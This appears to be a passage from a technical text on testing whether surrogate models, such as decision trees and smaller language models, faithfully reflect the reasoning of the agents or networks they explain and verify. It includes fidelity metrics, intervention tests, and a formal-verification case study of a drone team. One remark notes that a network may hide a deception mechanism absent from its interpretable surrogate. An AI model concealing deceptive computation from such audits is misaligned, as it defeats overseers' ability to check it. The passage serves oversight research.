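A control helps show how much of the effect comes from unnatural edits confusing the agent. The investigator makes edits that are just as unnatural but should be irrelevant to the agent's action, such as adding a patch of colour to the sky. If the agent changes its action in 15% of these cases, confusion could explain most of its 20% rate under the real edits.

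She can also avoid impossible states by editing the world in a simulator instead of editing the agent's input. When she moves the obstacle closer, the simulator recomputes everything that depends on its position, including the radar reading and the obstacle's size in the image. Every state is possible, but several features change at once, so she can no longer attribute the effect to one of them. For many purposes that is good enough, since "the agent brakes for near obstacles" is the right level of explanation for a driver.

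Sometimes only an impossible state can distinguish two rules. If the light always matches the pedal, "brakes because the light is on" and "brakes because the pedal was down" make the same predictions in every possible state. Their predictions would differ only if that link broke, for example because a bulb failed. The distinction may still matter to someone who needs the actual reasons, such as a court. The investigator should therefore report possible and impossible edits separately and explain which bear on her question.

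### Language models as stand-ins for one another

The largest comparison of this kind concerns language models. Researchers often cannot inspect a commercial model's internals, so they study an open model and hope the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well findings transfer among eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage.

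For a question $x$, a model's log-odds are

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true}\mid x) - \log P(\text{false}\mid x),$$

which is positive when the model favours "true". The researchers then deleted one sentence $i$ at a time and recorded the effect, $\Delta\ell(x,i) = \ell(x)-\ell(x_{\setminus i})$, for 27,516 deletions. For a surrogate $S$ and a target $T$, they computed two squared correlations:

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S,\ell_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\Delta\ell_T).$$

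The first measures whether the models agree on the answers and on how strongly they favour them, and the second whether the same sentences move both models. Over all 55 pairs of models, the medians were as follows:

| Questions included | Predictions ($F_{\text{pred}}$) | Deletion effects ($F_{\text{attr}}$) |
|---|---|---|
| All, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
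| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

In the top row, models agree more on the answer than on the reasons for it, but the gap nearly disappears when the questions are split by their correct answer. Before the split, prediction agreement was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons over seven test settings. Good models have high log-odds on true statements and low log-odds on false ones, so a plot of one model against another has two clusters, and the distance between the clusters raises the correlation. If the cluster centres were four standard deviations apart, $r^2$ would be 0.64 even for two models whose log-odds were unrelated within each cluster. This does not raise the correlation between deletion effects, because each effect compares a question with a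 shortened version of itself.

The last two rows even reverse the order. Chlenski and colleagues sensibly treat this as a diagnostic and not as a replacement for the main result, because keeping only the questions that both models get right cuts off part of the range of log-odds, and that alone lowers a correlation. The study therefore establishes that agreement on reasons is far from complete, but not that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons. Repeating the measurements gave a correlation of at least 0.913, so random error explains little of the shortfall from 1. Shuffling the deletion effects gave 0.175. A complete shuffle of so many values would give almost zero, so this one probably left part of the structure in place.

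Deleting a sentence can leave unnatural text, and Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge that this may have side effects. Restricting deletions to the passage, or adjusting for the length of the deleted text, changed $F_{\text{attr}}$ by less than 0.05.

For the models they could open, the researchers also compared attention, the weights that determine how much a network draws on each part of its input. Average attention was almost the same from model to model (median $r^2$ of 0.904), but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's deletion effects. Matching attention patterns could therefore mislead an auditor into thinking that two models respond alike when a sentence is removed. The models also agreed well on the size of the internal change caused by a deletion (0.843), but much less on how that change aligned with the direction that separates "true" from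 "false", on which the answer depends (0.201).

A surrogate's average accuracy can hide large differences between questions. Qwen 2.5-14B was used to identify the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. It picked the right one 82% of the time where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, but only 47% of the time on the other two thirds of the questions. Picking at random would be right 29% of the time, and picking by word overlap 63%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict whether it would pick the right sentence.

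A further experiment, on a different test with 400 items, changed the instructions that models receive before each question. Better instructions made the models' predictions agree more closely, raising the average $r^2$ from 0.385 to 0.480. But the *changes* that new instructions caused in one model barely correlated with those in another (0.092). Two models' answers can thus become more alike even though the models respond differently to the same intervention.

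### From language models to a tree

These language models were not trained to imitate one another, whereas a tree learns directly from its agent's actions, so the figures 0.718 and 0.451 do not predict how a tree will score. A tree might do better on both measures, or it might closely match the agent's predictions but barely match its reasons, as in the coin example.

The procedure does carry over. If the agent returns probabilities, an investigator can replace "true" and "false" with "brake" and "straight" and compute both correlations from queries alone. If it returns only an action, she has to use the changes counted in $R_{\text{edit}}$ and $P_{\text{edit}}$. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 models for a similar reason, because those models do not return probabilities. Many small edits also have no effect on trees because they do not cross a threshold.

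Splitting by class matters as much for a driving agent as for BoolQ. States with an obstacle ahead and states on an empty road form two clusters, and almost any surrogate will distinguish them. It is harder for a surrogate to match the agent *within* the states with an obstacle. Like rank correlation, this $r^2$ ignores errors of scale, so a surrogate whose braking probability always moves half as much as the agent's could still score perfectly.

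### Explanations with more than 90% fidelity

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied much the same question in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* and got a far more encouraging result. They used cheap language models to explain expensive ones and reported explanations with over 90% fidelity at about 11% of the cost. The explanations came from LIME and a version of SHAP, which both fit a simple model $g$ to the answers on 1,000 altered copies of an input.

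They fitted $g$ to the cheap model and measured how often $g$ predicted the expensive model's answers on altered inputs. The "90%" is this accuracy divided by that of an explanation fitted to the expensive model itself. They used only inputs on which both models gave the same answer, and approved a cheap model for a task only after a statistical test on up to 50 inputs.

A surrogate can score high on this measure even if its reasons differ from the expensive model's. Suppose the expensive model keeps its answer on 80% of the altered copies, and its own explanation predicts its answers 85% of the time. A useless explanation that always predicts the original answer is right 80% of the time, which is 94% of 85%. Its $F_{\text{attr}}$ would be undefined, because it predicts no effects to correlate. The two studies also use different inputs. Chlenski and colleagues' main figures include questions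 on which the models disagree, and the models' deletion effects correlated better (0.559 and 0.508) when both were right. The two results therefore do not contradict each other.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were useful. They removed the least important worked examples from GPT-4o's instructions while its performance stayed above 90% of its original level. Over eight tasks, explanations from cheap models allowed 91.7% as much shortening as GPT-4o's own explanations. Deleting examples at random allowed 76% as much, so the cheap models' explanations achieved about 65% of the gain over random deletion that GPT-4o's own explanations did. That may be enough for someone who wants a shorter prompt, but finding out why GPT-4o gave an answer requires the stricter comparison.

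### Comparing attributions and counterfactuals

An attribution is a score for how much each feature influenced one decision. The investigator can compute attributions for both policies in the same states and compare them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls this internal faithfulness and describes a version by Messalas and colleagues (2019), who measured how many of the top features the two models share. If $\text{Top}_k(s)$ and $\widehat{\text{Top}}_k(s)$ are the $k$ features with the highest scores for the agent and the surrogate, the average overlap over $n$ states is

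$$O_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\text{Top}_k(s_i)\cap\widehat{\text{Top}}_k(s_i)|}{k}.$$

Two random choices of three features from eight overlap by 37.5% on average, so an overlap of 60% is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The measure also ignores the direction of a feature's effect. Speed could be the top feature for both policies even if it made the agent more likely to brake and the surrogate less likely.

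Attributions are approximations, and errors in the method can make two policies look alike. For example, the agent might use one feature and the surrogate another, where the two features are always equal. Some versions of SHAP fill in unknown features with values that fit the known ones. Since either feature then reveals the other, each gets half the credit under both policies, and the overlap is perfect. Versions that fill in each feature independently would expose the difference, but they require querying the agent in states that cannot occur. An investigator who reports a high overlap needs to say which version she used.

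An average over all states can also hide a bad rule. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) scores fidelity separately for each rule because each rule describes only part of the data. It makes sense to score attributions separately for each leaf too, because a tree's reasons may be right in the leaf for open road and wrong in the leaf for junctions.

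A counterfactual is a small change to a state that would change the decision, such as "if the obstacle had been 4 metres further away, the car would not have braked". *Unifying VXAI* describes how Amparore and colleagues (2021) generate counterfactuals from both the agent and the surrogate and treat their similarity as a sign that the boundaries between decisions lie in similar places. This comparison can mislead because a state may have several equally small counterfactuals. The search may return a change in distance for the agent and a change in speed for the surrogate, even if either change would alter both models' decisions.

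A more direct test is to try the surrogate's counterfactuals on the agent. If the surrogate is a tree, the investigator can find the exact smallest change to a state that would change the tree's action by measuring how far the state is from each leaf with a different action. She then makes that change and queries the agent. If the agent's action changes as predicted in only 30 of 100 cases, the tree is usually wrong about what would change the agent's action. This test doesn't rely on a second approximation.

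### Swapping values inside the network

The tests so far treat the agent as a function from states to actions. An investigator with access to the network can also test whether something inside it plays the role of a condition in the surrogate. Barez and colleagues say one promising way to validate surrogates is to use interchange interventions, which swap internal values between two runs.

Suppose the surrogate's rule is to brake if an obstacle is near *and* the car is going faster than 30 km/h. The investigator believes that certain values in the network, $L$, represent "an obstacle is near". She then carries out the following steps:

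1. She picks a base state, in which the car is doing 60 km/h and the obstacle is far away. The agent drives straight.
2. She picks a source state, in which the obstacle is near but the car is doing only 20 km/h. The agent again drives straight.
3. She runs the network on the source state and records the values of $L$.
4. She runs it on the base state, but overwrites $L$ with the recorded values and lets the rest of the computation continue.
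5. She makes the same swap in the surrogate, where "near" now goes together with 60 km/h, so the surrogate predicts braking.

If the agent brakes, it has combined "near" from one state with the speed from the other, just as the rule requires. Copying the whole decision from either state could not have produced this result, because the agent brakes in neither. Let $Z$ be the surrogate's condition, and $b_i$ and $s_i$ the base and source states of pair $i$. The score over $n$ pairs is

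$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\pi(b_i;\,L\leftarrow L(s_i)) = \hat\pi(b_i;\,Z\leftarrow Z(s_i))\}.$$

If the surrogate predicts a new action in only 10% of the pairs, values with no influence on the agent would still score 90%. The investigator should therefore use pairs for which the swap is supposed to change the action, along with some for which it is not.

Finding $L$ is the difficult part, because "near" may be spread over hundreds of values that also represent other things. A flexible search may find some combination that behaves as desired on the pairs she used for the search, so she needs fresh pairs for the test. She should also repeat the whole search on a network with random weights. If the search scores nearly as well there, the original result is mostly due to the search's flexibility and is weak evidence about the agent. A failure is also ambiguous, because the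 network might compute the condition somewhere she did not look, or the swap might create a combination of internal values that never arises in normal operation.

A good score covers only the conditions tested. Barez and colleagues give the example of a safety team that finds no mechanism for deception in an interpretable surrogate. The original network could still contain one, because it may produce the same outputs by a different computation.

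### Checking the tests on agents with a planted rule

All of these tests can err in either direction, and nobody knows the right answer for a real agent. An investigator can measure the tests' error rates on agents whose rule she already knows. Barez and colleagues suggest basing shared benchmarks on toy models with known mechanisms, though they leave open whether explanations of a network's mechanism always have an objective right answer.

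She can write the agent's rule by hand, as Bewley and colleagues did for their simulated vehicles. She then knows the rule for certain, but the agent has none of the disorder of a trained network and may be unusually easy to test. Training a network on data that favour one rule is more realistic, but the network may learn a different rule, as the agent in the coin game did.

Training an agent without a particular input establishes at least one certain fact about its reasons. For example, an agent that never receives the brake light cannot depend on it directly. The investigator distils two surrogates from recordings of this agent. The first also has no access to the light. The second receives the light but not the distance to the obstacle, so it has to rely on the light. If both reach 97% fidelity, a useful test should pass the first and fail the second.

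Suppose she builds 20 such agents. The edit test passes 19 of the 20 sound surrogates and two of the 20 faulty ones, while the test of overlap in top features passes 18 sound ones and 12 faulty ones. If a new surrogate is equally likely to be sound or faulty, passing the edit test raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to about 90% ($0.95/(0.95+0.10)$). Passing the overlap test raises it only to 60%. These rates are rough because there are so few agents, and they apply to a new agent only to the extent that it resembles the 20 she built. A test that works on five named features may do much worse on an agent whose only input is pixels.

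## Carrying a proof about the surrogate over to the agent

Tests on sampled or edited states can reveal faults in an agent, but they cannot prove that it has none. A proof has to cover every state in a region, which is far easier for a decision tree than for a deep network, so some researchers verify a surrogate tree instead. If the network still chooses the actions, the proof applies to it only as far as the two policies agree.

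### Why a tree is easier to verify

Suppose an investigator wants to prove that a tree keeps the pole in cart-pole upright for 200 steps from any start in a given range. That range forms a box in the space of positions, velocities and angles. The tree's thresholds cut this box into smaller ones, and the tree takes the same action throughout each. She applies the laws of motion to each small box to get new boxes that contain every state the system could reach one step later. She does this for each of the 200 steps. If no box extends past the angle at which the pole counts as fallen, she has a proof. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies trees this way. It rounds the boxes outwards, so a verdict of "safe" is always a proof, but "unsafe" may be a false alarm.

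A network has no such short list of regions, because each of its units can be on or off and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of units. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that checking even a single decision over a region of inputs is NP-hard, and they name scale as the main obstacle to checking whole episodes.

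Bastani and colleagues compared how long it takes to verify a tree and a network in *Pong* by computing how far a state can change before the policy might choose another action. This took under three seconds per state for their 769-node tree. For a network, a specialised verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour, although it was computing a much less precise answer.

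### Which policy is in control

If operators deploy the tree, the proof applies directly. König and colleagues trained their trees directly on reward, so there was no network to compare them with. None of their cart-pole trees with a near-maximal return passed verification for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Retraining the trees from the states that had led to violations raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. In a second task, where a car must climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for every start position.

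If the network stays in control, it may not share a fault found in the tree, and a proof about the tree may not hold for it. Bastani and colleagues checked a 31-node tree that played a simplified version of *Pong* perfectly in tests. Using a verifier, they found a start near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. They added a node to the tree and proved that the new version never loses. The original network did not have this fault, but they had no way of knowing whether it had others, and the proof about the tree did not rule them out.

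Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert a network into a tree with the same output for every input, so engineers can verify the tree and run the network. Each split tests a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the tree can follow diagonal borders exactly but is harder for a person to read. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for a hill-climbing car, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. The networks were small, for example two hidden layers of eight units for cart-pole, and the tree's size grows quickly with the number of inputs. For larger networks, researchers usually have to accept an approximate tree and find out how much its errors matter.

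### A team of five drones

Farooq and Iqbal took this approach with the drone team mentioned earlier. Five drones share a 20-by-20 grid and have up to 200 steps to capture three fixed targets. At each step, every drone stays in place or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 messages to the drones within range. Neural networks control the drones, and decision trees stand in for the networks during verification.

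Trees fitted to the raw observations, 14 numbers such as position and velocity, matched the networks in only 78.2% of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 features. Adding spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised agreement to 89.4%. Message features raised it to 94.7%, and task features, such as the time remaining, raised it to 97.9%. Each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes, too many to read in full, so for audits Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

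They translated the trees into a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state, and used the program PRISM to compute the probabilities of events in it. To account for some of the trees' errors, the chain usually takes the tree's action in each leaf but takes a random alternative as often as the network departed from that action on held-out states.

Five drones have too many joint states to check together, so PRISM checks one pair at a time. The other drones in each model move according to frequencies measured in 1,000 separate rollouts. If the pairwise figures are correct, the sum of the ten pairs' collision probabilities is an upper limit on the team's collision probability.

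Sixteen of the 18 properties met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. The probability of a collision, for example, was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. One property that failed required at least a 50% probability of capturing all the targets within 200 steps, but the probability was 43.8%. Yet "at least three targets captured" passed with a threshold of 70%, although there are only three targets and the time limit is the same. The two results cannot both be right unless the definitions differ in some unstated way. PRISM computes the probability of whatever event its user has encoded, so an investigator has to check the encoding as well as the tree.

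### Simulating the original networks

Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six of the properties:

| Property | Trees, verified | Networks, simulated | Difference, in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Minimum distance always kept | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
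| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

The three safety properties in the table differ by at most 0.6 points. Farooq and Iqbal describe these differences as within the 95% intervals, but every difference is larger than its margin, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The networks also did better than the trees on all six properties, partly because of the random actions in the model. Without those actions, the trees' collision probability falls to 0.25% and their success at keeping the minimum distance rises to 97.6%. The verified figures were therefore cautious in this case, but the method doesn't guarantee that they will be.

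To explain why safety transferred better than target capture, Farooq and Iqbal looked at where the trees and networks disagreed. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone, while 68% occurred in crowded regions. This fits the result, because a wrong move in a crowd can delay a capture but can cause an immediate collision only if another drone is very close.

The trees may still be inaccurate near collisions. The 7% amounts to 0.15% of all decisions, so if drones were that close in only 1% of decisions, the trees would be wrong in 15% of those decisions. Differences in percentage points also make rare events look better matched. In relative terms, the trees' collision probability is 50% higher than the networks', while their probability of capturing all the targets is 9% lower.

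### What 97.9% agreement guarantees

Let $\hat p$ be the verified probability of a collision when the trees are in control, and $p$ the probability when the networks are. The earlier bound on the share of episodes with a disagreement gives

$$p \le \hat p + T\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.021$ and $T = 200$, the second term is 4.2, so the bound rules nothing out, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. They do not calculate how much agreement would be enough, so the calculations in the rest of this passage are not theirs.

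To guarantee a collision probability of at most 1% from a verified 0.3%, the disagreement rate must satisfy

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{0.01-0.003}{200} = 0.000035,$$

which means 99.9965% agreement. To establish this with 95% confidence, an investigator who finds no disagreements at all needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{0.000035} \approx 86{,}000$$

independent states from the networks' own episodes. A single disagreement would raise the number to about 136,000. Even if the trees had matched the networks on all 20,000 held-out pairs, and those pairs had been independent, the guaranteed limit would have been 3.3%.

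The requirement is stricter still because five drones act at once, and a disagreement by any of them can change what happens to the whole team. If $\varepsilon$ is the average disagreement rate per drone, the bound becomes

$$p \le \hat p + 5T\varepsilon .$$

At the measured rate, the second term is 21, the average number of disagreements in an episode of 1,000 decisions. A 1% guarantee requires $\varepsilon \le 0.000007$, and establishing that would take about 428,000 independent decisions without a disagreement. Testing whole episodes removes the need for the decisions to be independent. If the trees matched every action of all five drones in 427 independent episodes, the share of episodes with a disagreement would be below 0.7% with 95% confidence, and the guarantee would follow. The trees are far from passing that test, since they disagree with the networks an average of 21 times per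 episode.

The argument so far assumes that the verified 0.3% is exact, but that figure depends on the estimated movements of the other drones. When Farooq and Iqbal halved the data for those estimates, the collision probability shifted by 0.08 points. As a worst case, they allow an error of that size for each pair, which adds 0.8 points over ten pairs and brings the total to 1.1%, above the limit. For a team of seven, they calculate an extra 1.68 points but state that the total stays well below 1%, which cannot be right. The allowance is pessimistic because 0.08 points was the shift in the total, not in one pair, but the 0.3% is still an estimate, even for the trees.

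### What the simulation adds

The simulation avoids these difficulties because it tests the networks directly. A collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 episodes means about 20 collisions. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true collision probability in at least 95% of repeated experiments. For 20 collisions, it runs from 0.12% to 0.31%, which is below the 1% limit.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval and warns that the usual textbook interval can miss the true value more often than its stated error rate. After 1,000 episodes without a collision, for example, the textbook interval runs from 0 to 0, while the Clopper–Pearson interval extends to 0.37%.

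The result holds only for the kind of starts used in the simulation. The starts were random, but five drones placed independently on 400 cells would share a cell about 2.5% of the time. The simulation must have excluded such starts, because its collision rate was only 0.2%. The result may also be an average over several teams. If the study's five random seeds correspond to five separately trained teams with 2,000 episodes each, all 20 collisions could have come from one team, which would then have collided in 1% of its episodes.

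The simulation supports the 1% limit without the trees. The trees still give auditors explicit thresholds to examine, and PRISM can recheck the properties for other starting positions without refitting the trees. Farooq and Iqbal present their framework as a practical bridge to formal safety procedures.

The second advantage is smaller than it looks. Clustered starts can lower fidelity, so the investigator would have to measure fidelity again, and she could simulate the networks from the new starts just as easily. PRISM can also compute probabilities too small for simulation to detect. To show by simulation that a collision happens less than once in a million episodes, she would need about three million episodes without a collision. But with 2.1% disagreement, there is little reason to believe that such a small probability applies to the networks.

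A verified tree is more useful for finding faults. If PRISM or another verifier finds a starting state from which the trees collide, the investigator can run the networks from the same state. One collision proves that the networks can fail, regardless of the trees' fidelity. If the networks don't collide, as with the simplified *Pong* network, she has lost only the time spent running them.

### Stricter guarantees

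Farooq and Iqbal propose to replace each estimated probability in their model with a 99% Clopper–Pearson interval and have PRISM assume the worst value within it. They expect intervals 0.03 to 0.05 wide, which would raise the collision limit to about 0.8%. These widths look optimistic because the median situation in their data has only 87 samples. With that many, even an action that the networks never took gets an interval from 0 to 0.059. Each interval also covers only an action's average frequency across situations of one kind. The networks might take that action every time in one particular state, and a proof would have to allow for that.

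Another proposal is to use contracts, such as a requirement that a drone within three cells of another send an "avoid" message at least 90% of the time. The investigator then verifies each drone on the assumption that the others keep their contracts, but she still has to show separately that the networks keep them.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, build the surrogate's error into the proof. They study whether small changes to an image can alter a network's classification. In a small region around the image, they fit a linear surrogate to the gap between the score of each wrong class and that of the right one, together with a margin $\lambda$ that covers the largest error on the samples. With $m$ fitted quantities and

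$$K \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta}+m\right)$$

random samples, the error exceeds $\lambda$ in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the region, with confidence $1-\eta$. If the surrogate's gap plus $\lambda$ is negative throughout the region, the network's classification is correct in all but that share.

For 50 inputs, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 95% confidence, this takes about 11,000 samples. Direct sampling can support the same statement about the network with 299 correct classifications in a row. Li and colleagues do the extra work because direct sampling often overestimates how much change a network can withstand, while their margin gives more realistic estimates. For an agent, though, the remaining 1% applies to every decision, so the $T\varepsilon$ problem returns over 200 decisions.

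*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) avoids adding up errors over an episode because its surrogate predicts a property of the whole run. The prediction is guaranteed to be within $\delta$ of the true value with a stated probability. For the drones, such a surrogate could use their starting positions to predict the smallest distance between any two of them during the run. If it predicted 4 cells and $\delta$ were 1, the drones would stay at least 3 cells apart with the stated probability. This surrogate does not choose actions, so it cannot explain why a drone turned left.
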